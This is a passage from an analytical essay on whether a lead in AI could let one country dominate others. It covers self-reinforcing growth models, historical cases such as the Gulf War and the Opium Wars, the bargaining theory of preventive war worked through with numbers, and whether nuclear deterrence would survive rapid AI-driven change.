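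Espionage could be quicker still. Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that someone could explain the key algorithms in a one-hour call. Even without that explanation, a thief who took a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, could start using the system for research at once. The victim might not find out for a long time. AI Prospects' *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation discovered in 2023 after years inside critical American infrastructure.

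Most of these methods keep a follower close to the leader without letting it pass. They also may not speed up when research does, since recruiting a spy or waiting for a rival to publish takes about as long as it ever did. If research runs ten times faster and copying still takes the same number of months, the follower falls ten times as far behind, measured in years of ordinary progress. A follower with good AI of its own could probably copy faster, because its AI could reconstruct a design from a few clues, but a country without such AI would have no similar way to keep up.

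The leader can use export controls to limit its rival's computing power and secrecy to limit copying. Ahmed lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese laboratories. Secrecy would cost AI companies revenue, though, because they earn their money by selling access to the models they would have to hide.

AI that improves AI could be the strongest force for widening the gap. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models two rival blocs in which this force works against diffusion, which narrows the gap. If the gap in AI quality shrinks by 14% a year, it halves in about five years. Two feedbacks slow or reverse this narrowing. Wider use of AI generates experience that improves it, and better AI is used more widely. If the gaps in quality and use would each close at 20% a year without these feedbacks, two feedbacks of 20% a year are just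 enough to stop them from closing, and stronger ones make them widen. The lead can therefore keep growing indefinitely even if the leader's AI never improves itself.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with widely varying assumptions. In about a fifth of the runs the two blocs converged, and in about half the leader became a hundred times richer than the other bloc within 20 years. These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. In about five-eighths of the runs, a lead in AI quality was self-reinforcing from the start. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. The results are therefore a good reason to find out whether AI progress is self-reinforcing, which the model can't determine.

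The length of the head start made less difference. When investment responded quickly, lengthening the head start from three months to two years raised the share of cases with a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62%. Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. The strongest campaign to deny the leader chips and slow its expansion prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without self-reinforcing AI, but in only 12% of cases with it.

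### Whether a short lead would repeat the Gulf War

Aschenbrenner's comparison with the 1991 Gulf War rests on how one-sided the war was. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops and tanks as the coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. As he recounts in *Situational Awareness*, the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition's advantages were technologies Iraq could understand, such as guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

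A lead of one to three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress only if technology advances between seven and 30 times faster than usual. At a tenfold speed-up, the leader would need a lead of two to three years. China's average lag of seven months would then equal about six years of progress, and it would take a 34-fold speed-up for it to equal 20. Aschenbrenner replies that in a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI that is far superior. That might be true, but it makes the argument depend on the software feedback loop, which is much less certain than a general acceleration.

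Technology alone does not explain the coalition's victory in the Gulf War. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the new weapons were so devastating because the Iraqis were badly trained. Iraqi units had dug poor positions and often failed to post sentries, and American Marines in tanks designed around 1960 also broke through with very few losses. The coalition had bombed the Iraqis for more than five weeks before its ground troops attacked. Its soldiers also already had their weapons and had practised with them, whereas a country with a lead in AI research would still have to build new weapons and train soldiers to use them.

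Countries also misjudge what new technology will do in battle. AI Prospects gives the examples of tanks and machine guns in the First World War, radar and strategic bombing in the Second, and small drones more recently, none of which performed as people expected. It concludes that no state can be confident of winning an AI arms race, though it says the gap could eventually grow so large that the winner would be obvious.

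A battlefield victory does not necessarily give the winner control. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for twelve years after losing the Gulf War. In 2003 an American-led force took Baghdad within about three weeks, then spent years fighting insurgents with far simpler weapons. The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead of decades, combined with better training, can destroy a conventional army, but weak evidence that a lead of months would let one great power rule another.

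### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A state that could rule all others would have what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. Military superiority is the obvious route to it. Forethought considers another, in which a country grows its economy until it produces nearly everything in the world, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms.

If the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow exponentially at the same rate, it stays eight times the size. But if AI and robots supply the labour, a larger economy can build more of them and so grow faster. In Forethought's simple equation, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy. If one country starts twice as large as another, then by the time it has grown tenfold it is eleven times the size of the smaller one, which has not yet doubled.

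Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if the other countries traded freely among themselves, their combined economy would be three times the size of America's and would grow faster. To outgrow the world, a country or alliance would need to start with more than half of its output. The United States and its allies already have that much. Forethought thinks America could also reach that share alone through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would make up about 73% of the world's total.

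However, no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines and materials from many countries, including lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Forethought supposes that breaking off trade might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. That would be a disaster today, but an economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, and a government that wanted dominance badly enough might accept the loss. Members of an alliance also have a reason not to leave partners behind, since they could be left behind next. If 51 of a hundred equal partners left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25.

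Forethought regards copying as the most serious objection. To prevent it, the American government would have to stop its companies from selling their best products abroad, keep out spies and hackers, and prevent anyone from taking exported machines apart. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to block the spread of technology. An alliance might manage that by extending today's controls on AI chips, and so might a small group that had seized power. Democracies with competing companies would find it much harder, so a country seems unlikely to dominate the world economy by accident.

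### Britain's lead over China

In the Opium Wars, Britain used its industrial lead to coerce China. When China tried to stop British merchants from selling opium, Britain sent a fleet. During the First Opium War, from 1839 to 1842, British steamships towed sailing warships up Chinese rivers and attacked junks that could not move against the wind. The best known steamship, the *Nemesis*, had an iron hull and could enter water too shallow for larger warships. In 1842 the British took the city where the Grand Canal crosses the Yangtze, cutting an important supply route to Beijing, and the Chinese government gave in. It ceded Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and paid 21 million silver dollars. After a second war, from 1856 to 1860, Britain and France extracted further concessions.

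Britain forced a treaty on China despite having a much smaller economy. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that China produced about a third of the world's output in 1820 and Britain about a twentieth. Britain needed only a military lead in the places where it fought and enough ships to use it. Even so, it never came close to governing China. A state could therefore be strong enough to force a treaty on its rivals without having anything like a decisive strategic advantage.

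Britain had been industrialising for about 70 years when the first war began. A seven-month lag would equal 70 years of ordinary progress only if technology advanced 120 times faster than usual. The case shows what a large gap can do, but the present gap between the United States and China would have to grow enormously to be comparable.

Other countries eventually caught up. By 1913 the United States and Germany both had greater industrial output than Britain. Japan, which American warships had forced to open its ports in 1854, defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. In the twentieth century, as Forethought notes, Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States by adopting existing technology.

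A temporary lead can have lasting results if the leader uses it to take something its rivals cannot take back. Britain, for example, kept Hong Kong until 1997, long after it had lost its industrial lead. Claiming the solar system's energy would be the extreme case, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches the earth.

### Countries without frontier AI

Most countries will not build frontier AI, and their prospects depend heavily on how much computing power it takes. If the important capabilities require far more than companies have invested so far, Pruet and colleagues expect that only the United States and perhaps China could reach them. Other states could then fall further behind in technology and risk becoming militarily irrelevant unless international agreements protected them. If the capabilities require very little computing power, small groups could develop dangerous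 weapons. Neil Thompson, whom they interviewed, describes a third possibility, in which discoveries start to come from new places around the world and upset the balance of power.

Open-weight models give these countries a way to take part. Kimi K3's licence allows anyone to use, modify and distribute the model, and TechInformed reports that the licence's conditions for large commercial services do not apply to internal use. A defence ministry could run the model on its own computers without permission from Moonshot or the Chinese government. The best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so even a poor country could stay close to the frontier. However, it would need enough chips to run many copies, and Chinese companies could stop publishing their models at any time.

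A country with strong industry would also have something to sell. Forethought imagines American AI systems instructing German workers in German factories on how to build new kinds of robots. If several AI companies competed for the work, the Germans might keep most of the profit, and the robots would be in Germany. If there were only one AI company, most of the profit would go to America. Countries with neither frontier AI nor much industry would be weakest, because they would have little to offer.

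## Why a fast shift in power can lead to war

A country that sees itself falling behind could accept a smaller share of territory, trade or influence instead of fighting, and its stronger rival could leave it with enough to make an attack pointless. Both would avoid the deaths and expense of a war. The bargaining theory of war offers an explanation for why governments sometimes fail to reach such a deal even when they weigh their choices rationally. It is the best support for the premise that fast shifts in power are dangerous, and it is precise enough to work through with numbers.

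### Why there is almost always a better deal than war

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) sets out the modern version of the puzzle. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each of them. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them 20. Fighting is then worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each state, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than 30.

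Making one side stronger shifts the range of deals both sides would accept but does not close it. If the stronger side's chance of winning rises to 70%, it will insist on more than 50, and the weaker side will settle for anything above 10. They can then agree on any share for the stronger side between 50 and 90. This range is as wide as the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so unequal power alone cannot explain a war.

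Fearon finds two explanations for war convincing: governments hide things from each other, and they cannot bind themselves to keep their promises. He is less convinced that wars happen because some prizes cannot be divided, since governments can usually compensate the side that goes without or take turns. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the two sides could settle even an indivisible prize without fighting by drawing lots, with odds that match their chances in a war. But whoever lost the draw might fight anyway, so the obstacle is again that governments cannot bind themselves to keep their promises.

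### Strength that a rival cannot see

Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, most Russian officials held the Japanese army in contempt. Japan's leaders were willing to compromise if Russia would, and the Russians might have offered better terms if they had known how good the Japanese forces were. But the Japanese government had no safe way to convince them. The Russians would have dismissed claims of strength as a bluff, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia prevent it.

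AI makes it harder for rival states to judge their relative strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that a government can count planes and missiles but has only imprecise tests for AI. One side may also have secretly broken into the other's systems before a crisis begins, so both enter it expecting to win. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, adds that a state with a secret technological advantage may be unable to demonstrate it on a small scale without letting its rival study it and respond.

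Hidden information cannot fully explain why states fight. In the usual models, two states that know everything about each other never go to war. Powell objects that this does not fit the outbreak of war in 1939. The British government was at first unsure what Hitler wanted and made repeated concessions to find out. As it learned more, it became surer that no terms it could accept would satisfy him, and so it went to war. Powell therefore puts more weight on commitment problems, which can cause war even when both sides know exactly how strong the other is.

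### A state that expects to be weaker next year

Suppose control of a disputed region is worth 1 unit a year. A government that values each year's benefits at nine-tenths of the previous year's would value permanent control at 10 units. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war this year and a 30% chance from next year on. The winner keeps the region for good, and the war does the declining state damage worth *c* whichever side wins.

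If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − *c*, or 6 − *c*.

To keep the peace, the rising state can hand over the whole region this year, which is worth 1. But next year it will have no reason to give more than the declining state could then get by fighting. That is 3 − *c*, or nothing at all if the war would cost more than 3. The best peaceful deal is therefore worth

1 + 0.9 × (the larger of 0 and 3 − *c*)

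If *c* is 2, fighting is worth 4 to the declining state and peace is worth 1.9, so it attacks. Both states would do better under a permanent deal that let the declining state keep 45% of the region's benefits. The rising state would gladly promise this today, but both states know it would want to break the promise next year.

The declining state fights whenever *c* is below 5, which is half the value of the prize. (Fearon's published formula gives a threshold of 23 for these numbers, because in it the declining state's share can fall below zero once the war costs more than 3.) If the declining state's chance of winning falls only to 59%, it never fights, because a year's control of the region outweighs the small loss of strength.

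The declining state in this example fights to avoid the terms it would have to accept later, even though it does not expect its rival to attack.

The speed of the decline matters as well as its size. Spreading the same fall evenly over several years gives these results:

| Years for the chance of victory to fall from 60% to 30% | The declining state fights if war costs less than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
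| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 0.5 |
| 7 or more | it never fights |

The rising state can hand over only one year's benefits each year. If its rival loses more than that in bargaining strength during the year, no offer can make up for the loss. More frequent talks would not help, because they would not increase how much the rising state can give in a year. A tenfold acceleration could therefore turn a harmless ten-year decline into a one-year decline that leads to war.

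The threshold of 5 assumes that the rising state would drive the hardest possible bargain next year. Powell also considers a rising state that is as generous as it can credibly promise to be, keeping only what it could have won by force. If war does equal damage to both sides, the declining state then fights only when *c* is below about 1.2. Between 1.2 and 5, peace depends on how the declining state expects its rival to behave, so a reputation for restraint matters a great deal.

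Powell's general rule is that war becomes unavoidable when the shift in power is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. If governments are very patient and war would destroy a tenth of the prize, the declining side's chance of victory would have to fall by more than 11 percentage points to make war unavoidable. If war would destroy a fifth, the fall would have to exceed 25 points. If it would destroy half or more, the fall would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible, so under this rule no shift in power, however sudden, could make such a war worth starting.

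### When the future looks worse than nothing

That reassuring result assumes that the worst outcome for the declining state is losing the whole prize. A government might instead expect its rival to overthrow it, or even to kill much of its population. If it values that future at −10, peace is worth 1 − 9, or −8, while fighting is still worth 6 − *c*. It will fight at any cost below 14, which is more than the whole prize is worth. If losing the war would bring the same disaster, the limit falls to 10, which is still twice the original limit.

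Leaders can choose war without being sure that disaster would otherwise follow. A one-in-ten chance of a future worth −100 has the same effect on their decision as the certainty of one worth −10. The rival's good intentions may not do much to prevent war, because a promise from today's president does not bind the next one.

Fear of destruction also gives a government a reason not to go to war, because a nuclear war might be just as bad as the disaster the government already fears. Leaders would then have to judge which disaster is more likely, with very little evidence.

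### Whether AI would shift power this fast

Pruet and colleagues apply this reasoning to two countries, one of which is permanently behind in AI. The trailing country loses more by attacking than by waiting if AI improves gradually. But if AI improves abruptly and quickly gives the leader a decisive advantage, waiting may harm the trailing country more than a war would. They add that a government is less likely to attack if it believes it has time to respond.

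A rough calculation using China's average lag of seven months assumes that two countries start with equal military power, that each one's chance of victory matches its share of their combined power, and that the gap opens within a year. If military power grows by 30% a year, the lag reduces the lagging country's chance of victory from 50% to 46%, and in the example above it never fights. If military power doubles every year, its chance drops to 40%, and it fights if the war costs less than about 4 in the example's units.

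A state's incentive to attack a rising rival early depends on how fast the rival's usable military power is growing, which would probably be much slower than growth in AI. Delays in building and adopting new weapons therefore help protect against preventive war. A state that learns of a rival's new fleet two years before it is ready, for example, has time to build up its own forces, negotiate or find an ally.

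Pruet and colleagues also describe "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow fields. This description fits the systems of late 2026, which are much better at finding flaws in codes than at planning research. A narrow advance usually shifts overall power less, and the threatened country often has an easier response than war, such as replacing vulnerable cryptography. An advance that revealed the locations of missile submarines would be far more dangerous, because a navy cannot replace them within months.

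AI could also increase the advantage of striking first. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight, but would shoot the other in the back if they could. If war costs two states 20 out of 100 each, this advantage alone rules out peace only when striking first raises the chance of victory by more than 40 percentage points. Few weapons have ever done that. A cyberattack that blinded an enemy's forces in the first hour might come closer, but the attacker could not be sure beforehand that it would work.

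Powell describes another route to war that doesn't require a sudden shift in power. A government may decide that eliminating a threat once would cost less than arming against it indefinitely. If weapons became obsolete every few years, deterring a rival would become much more expensive, and some governments might go to war rather than keep paying for it.

### The argument that racing invites attack

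In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the bargaining logic to argue against an American race to superintelligence. Advocates of a race say the winner will gain a decisive military advantage. If China's leaders believe this too, they have a strong reason to attack before the United States finishes. Katzke and Futerman expect that China would try to keep the attack limited, using cyberattacks, conventional missiles or perhaps small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories. China's leaders would be gambling that the United States would not respond with a full nuclear strike.

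Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could race without provoking such an attack. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have less reason to race. The United States might hide its progress, but its power use, chip supplies and staff would probably reveal it. Or China might think it could win, but this would require a race so close that neither side could slow down for safety without risking defeat.

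This argument is persuasive as an objection to racing, and Rendall and colleagues find the same gap in Aschenbrenner's plan, which seems to assume that China would stand by while America pulled ahead. The argument is much weaker as a forecast of war, because Katzke and Futerman adopt their opponents' assumption that AI would give the winner a decisive advantage and do not argue for it themselves. They cite a war game in which the runners-up often went to war, but people who play a game about transformative AI already take the technology seriously, and government ministers might not.

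Chinese spying might make war slightly less likely. If China can steal American research, it stays close behind and has less reason to attack. With perfect American security, China could catch up only by destroying some of what the United States has built. However, theft would also spread dangerous technology.

Cotton-Barratt argues that promises would lose their value during such a race. Governments keep many of their promises today because they will deal with each other again and can expect punishment if they cheat. A country far enough ahead would have no punishment to fear. Cotton-Barratt also worries that leaders could fail to find a stable deal in time, even when one exists. They might misunderstand the new technology, hold out for terms they wrongly think are fair, or refuse out of national pride to share authority.

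Some deals would themselves change the balance of power. Powell gives the example of the Golan Heights, captured by Israel from Syria in 1967, which give an advantage to whichever army holds them. Giving up such ground weakens a state in the next negotiation, where its rival can ask for more. Similarly, a country that hands over a million advanced chips to settle one dispute strengthens its rival for the next. In Powell's model, small concessions that shift power gradually need not lead to war, but a concession that shifts it a lot at once can, which is a reason to trade chips in modest batches.

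### Why the weaker state might not attack

A government has to believe in the threat before it attacks. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, since nobody has ever dealt with one. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they stay sceptical, they will see less reason for war.

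The most direct study of the question is RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in which Burdette and Demelash set out the factors that make preventive war more or less likely and apply them to AGI. In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) reads their work as showing that the danger depends on what leaders believe. He sees a problem here for people who advise governments, because explaining how powerful AI may become could also give leaders a reason to attack. Cotton-Barratt still favours explaining, since a plan that relies on keeping leaders ignorant is fragile. That seems right, because a government that ignored AI for years and then became alarmed within a week would have no time to think through its response.

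An attack might also fail. A RAND analyst's essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The attacker would also need reliable intelligence on its rival's progress, and AI development has no obvious point at which to strike. Trained models are easy to copy and hide, so the attacker could destroy many buildings and still miss the model it was targeting.

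Partial success is worth much less than victory. The government that values its future at −10 would accept losses of up to 14 in a war that might settle the dispute. A strike that only postponed the disaster by two years would be worth at most about 3.4, even if the government controlled the whole disputed region in the meantime. The government would then face the same choice again, with an angrier rival.

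The best reason to doubt that a fast shift in power would lead to war is that both leading countries have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues, citing Burdette and Demelash, find it hard to imagine either country starting a war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless, and a data centre training a new model looks much like one that streams films. Rendall and colleagues think this could change if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. They point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war to stop a change in the balance of power.

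The Cuban missile crisis supports this argument only in part. President Kennedy took a grave risk, but he rejected an air strike on the missiles, chose a naval blockade, and ended the crisis with a bargain that included a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. A government frightened by a rival's AI would probably also begin with something short of open attack, such as sabotage or a blockade. The danger is that the other side might retaliate, or that either side might misjudge what the other would tolerate.

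Taiwan is the obvious place for a fast shift in power to lead to war, since its factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war. The Chinese government might be less willing to back down if it thought its position would weaken with time, and the American government might be too if it feared losing the chips.

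Great powers can also be drawn into other countries' wars. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue that research on AI and war has almost ignored smaller conflicts, although 2024 had 61 armed conflicts involving a state, the most since records began in 1946. They give the example of India and Pakistan, which rival great powers now support. They think AI will probably make such conflicts harder to contain, partly because autonomous weapons leave great powers less time to restrain the countries they support, but they do not estimate the size of this effect.

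### Three cases from the twentieth century

The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, a claim Fearon quotes with approval. The example theorists use most is the outbreak of the First World War. Russia had lost badly to Japan in 1905 but was rebuilding quickly by 1914. Its new army programme would have added nearly half a million men by 1917, and new railways would have carried them to the German border faster. This threatened Germany's plan to defeat France before Russia was ready.

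According to the German foreign secretary's later account, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would complete its rearmament in two or three years. Moltke thought that Germany still had a chance of winning and should not wait. In the theory's terms, Russia could not credibly promise not to use the army it would have by 1917.

Other evidence fits less well. Germany had a much better opportunity in 1905, when Russia's army was beaten and its cities were in revolt, but it did not attack. Some historians, following Fritz Fischer, think German leaders wanted to expand and would have found a reason to fight anyway. The forecast that frightened Moltke also turned out to be wrong. Russia collapsed in revolution in 1917, though the war did much to cause that. Fear of Russian growth probably made German leaders more willing to risk war in July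 1914, but it took an assassination and a chain of alliances to start one.

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is harder for the theory to explain. The United States knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build its own bombs, and it is hard to imagine a larger shift in power between two hostile countries. A few American officers favoured going to war before the Soviets had the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening war, but President Truman did not attack.

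Several facts help to explain his restraint. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty two years later, too few to be sure of defeating a country as large as the Soviet Union. The Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. In the summer of 1949, American intelligence thought the first Soviet test would most probably come in 1953, but it came that August. The government therefore expected a destructive war with an uncertain result, and thought it had several more years to decide. Many Americans would also have thought an unprovoked attack monstrous, which the model can include only by raising *c*.

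The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme. In 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would support action against it, but Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials studied air strikes the following year. A State Department analysis concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify strikes, and in September President Johnson's senior advisers recommended against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb a month later. In 1969, after border clashes with China, a Soviet official asked an American diplomat how the United States would react if the Soviet Union struck the Chinese sites, but the Soviet Union did not attack.

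Governments have attacked when the target was weaker and easier to destroy. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Neither country had nuclear weapons, and each attack had to destroy only one site. Iraq responded to the 1981 attack by starting a larger programme in secret. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and an attack on AI development in either country would have to destroy many sites, so the strikes that governments called off are a better comparison.

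These cases do not refute the theory, since it predicts peace when the expected losses from war are large enough. But if one can explain every war by small expected losses and every peace by large ones, the theory will not be much use for prediction unless someone can estimate the losses in advance. It is better at identifying what would make war more likely, such as a larger or faster shift in power, or a way to attack with fewer losses.

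### What the statistics can tell

The political scientist Graham Allison, who popularised the phrase "Thucydides' Trap", counted sixteen cases since about 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and found that twelve ended in war. This does not mean that the United States and China have a 75% chance of war. Critics dispute which cases belong on the list, and three of the four peaceful cases, including the Cold War, are from the twentieth century.

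Most of the larger datasets record the shift in power that occurred, but leaders act on the shift they expect. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), the political scientists Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson estimated the shifts that governments could have foreseen, and found that war became more likely as the expected shift grew. This supports the theory, but the evidence comes mostly from wars between countries without nuclear weapons, and from shifts much slower than a century of progress in a decade.

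In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro explain why sudden shifts in power may be rare in such data. They point out that most of these shifts result from a government's decision to arm, and that a government has a reason not to begin if its rivals can see the programme and could stop it by force. War becomes likely when rivals can't tell whether a programme exists, because they may then attack on suspicion. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when the feared weapons programme no longer existed.

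The argument fits AI well. Companies build AI mainly for commercial reasons, so a government will not give it up merely because a rival feels threatened. The same data centre can also design both drugs and missiles. A rival that cannot see which it is designing may assume the worst, as American officials did about Iraq. But attacking a nuclear power on suspicion would be far more dangerous than attacking Iraq was.

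Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, accepts that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but denies that they are sufficient. Many pairs of countries hide their strength and distrust each other's promises without ever fighting. Whether a given crisis ends in war is partly chance, so the outcome can't be fully explained even afterwards. On this view, a fast shift in power makes war more likely, but nobody should expect to predict when or where it would break out.

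### Whether abundance would make conquest pointless

If AI made everyone rich, governments might have much less to fight about. Rendall and colleagues list this among the ways AI could promote peace, and it is the most hopeful reply to the theory of preventive war. If the world economy grew a hundredfold, a declining country that kept only 5% of it would have five times as much as the whole world produces today. It would gain little by fighting for more, its rival would gain little by breaking a promise to leave it that much, and both would have more to lose.

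The point about promises matters most because it directly addresses the commitment problem. In the worked example, the rising state breaks its promise because the region is still worth having. If it already had more than it could use, it would lose almost nothing by keeping its promise.

But wealth does not satisfy every motive for war. Cotton-Barratt thinks that abundance should make peaceful deals possible, but warns that many people and institutions value power for its own sake, so a share of the goods might not content them. Land is limited however rich the world becomes, and only one country can be the leading power. A country with 5% of an enormous economy might have very comfortable citizens, but it would be at the mercy of the country with the other 95%, and its generals would still worry about what would happen if the richer country went back on the deal.

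In *The Great Illusion*, a bestseller of 1910, Norman Angell similarly argued that trade and finance had tied the industrial countries so closely together that conquest could no longer make the victor richer. He was largely right about the economics, and the First World War left both winners and losers poorer. But the German generals who feared Russia in 1914 were concerned with security rather than profit.

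Automation might weaken Angell's argument that conquest is unprofitable. A conqueror gets little from a modern city if its engineers flee or refuse to work, but robots could keep a captured mine or factory running without them. The defenders could try to prevent this by locking or wrecking the machines before they left, so it is hard to say how much a conqueror would gain.

The wealth would also come late. Even if output doubled every year, it would take nearly seven years to grow a hundredfold, and the first doublings would probably be slower. Leaders might have to decide whether to attack in the first year or two, when they could already see a rival's lead in AI but most of the predicted wealth had not arrived. Abundance could do a great deal to prevent wars fought for gain, but it would do much less to prevent wars fought out of fear, which include most preventive wars.

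## Whether nuclear deterrence would survive rapid technical change

Nuclear deterrence is the strongest objection to the argument that a compressed century could destabilise the international order. Even a weak state is too dangerous to invade if it can destroy its attacker's cities, so nuclear weapons may already keep a country safe however far it falls behind. A country with that protection has little reason to start a preventive war.

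### Wrestling matches and auctions

Fearon makes the fullest case for the objection in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues. He starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's point, made in the 1960s, that armies once had to defeat an enemy's forces before they could do the most harm to its people, whereas a nuclear missile can destroy a city even if the side that launches it is losing the war. Such missiles can't be reliably intercepted, or reliably destroyed before launch if their owner has protected them well. Fearon concludes that a bigger army or economy no longer lets one state overrun another that has a secure second strike.

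His example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's and 2% of China's, and a tiny economy. Before 1945 such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous, even though America has thousands more warheads. The example is imperfect because North Korea also has a defence treaty with China and can bombard Seoul with ordinary artillery, and both protected it before its first nuclear test in 2006.

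Fearon compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide the winner. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent.

Suppose conquering a neighbour is worth 10 units to the attacker, staying in power is worth 500 to the neighbour's government, and a nuclear war would do 1,000 units of damage to each. The attacker should accept at most a 1% risk of nuclear war, while the defender would accept up to 50%. Doubling the attacker's army would not change either limit. Even if missile defences halved the damage the attacker expected, its limit would rise only to 2%.

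Partial protection against nuclear attack matters more when both sides value the disputed territory equally. If Taiwan were worth 100 to each of two powers, and each expected to lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, each would accept up to a 10% risk of war over it. A power that halved its expected losses would accept up to 20%, so it could win a crisis without being safe from nuclear war. Fearon's argument is therefore much stronger for invasions of a nuclear state's homeland than for disputes over territory that both sides want badly.

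### Why a disarming strike is so difficult

Fearon argues that AGI could undo the effects of nuclear weapons only by making possible either a strike that destroys all of a rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, trucks carrying missiles, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. If it had a 99% chance of destroying each of a hundred separate targets, its chance of destroying them all would be 37%. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, it would need a chance of about 99.9% against each.

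That calculation assumes that each target's survival is independent of the others'. A single breakthrough that revealed every submarine would make success against all of them much more likely, but a single hidden fault could also make the whole attack fail. Even a small failure would be disastrous, because one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in March 2026.

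Nobody can rehearse such a strike against the real target. Navies can practise following a rival's submarines in peacetime, which might give an attacker good evidence about that part of the plan, but it would have to trust simulations for the rest. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official interviewed with Winter-Levy, asks whether a president would believe an AI system's report of where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A cautious president would want to know how often the system had been right before, but it would have no track record for an attack of this kind.

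The defender can also make the attacker's task harder. Decoys multiply the number of targets, and commanders can choose routes at random. If they choose in private, no amount of intelligence lets an attacker predict the routes in advance. Fearon relays Andrew Lim's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of hostile navies. A state that no longer trusted its missiles could turn to other delivery systems, as Russia has done with Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo.

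An attacker might try to block the order to retaliate rather than destroy the weapons. Nuclear states already prepare for this. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch a retaliatory strike if its leaders were dead.

Fearon admits that his argument would fail if AGI could control the minds of a country's leaders or generals. But he thinks debate is pointless if one side can invent any power it likes for AGI, which he compares to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. That complaint is fair, but his own argument is only that he cannot see how a government could ever be confident enough to strike, which is weaker than showing that no government could be.

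### Whether enough computing power could find everything

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, tries to show this in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), on which Fearon relies. An attacker would have to combine readings from many sensors into one picture of where every weapon is, a task called sensor fusion. Geist argues that this may be computationally intractable, meaning the work grows so fast with the number of objects that no computer, even a quantum one, could finish it in time.

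The number of ways to match readings from different sensors grows quickly with the number of objects. If three sensor networks each pick up the same ten objects, without labels, there are about 13 trillion ways to work out which readings belong to the same object. If the defender adds ten convincing decoys, the number rises to about 6 followed by 36 zeros. Good methods do not check every possibility, but with three or more sensors no known method guarantees the best match quickly in every case.

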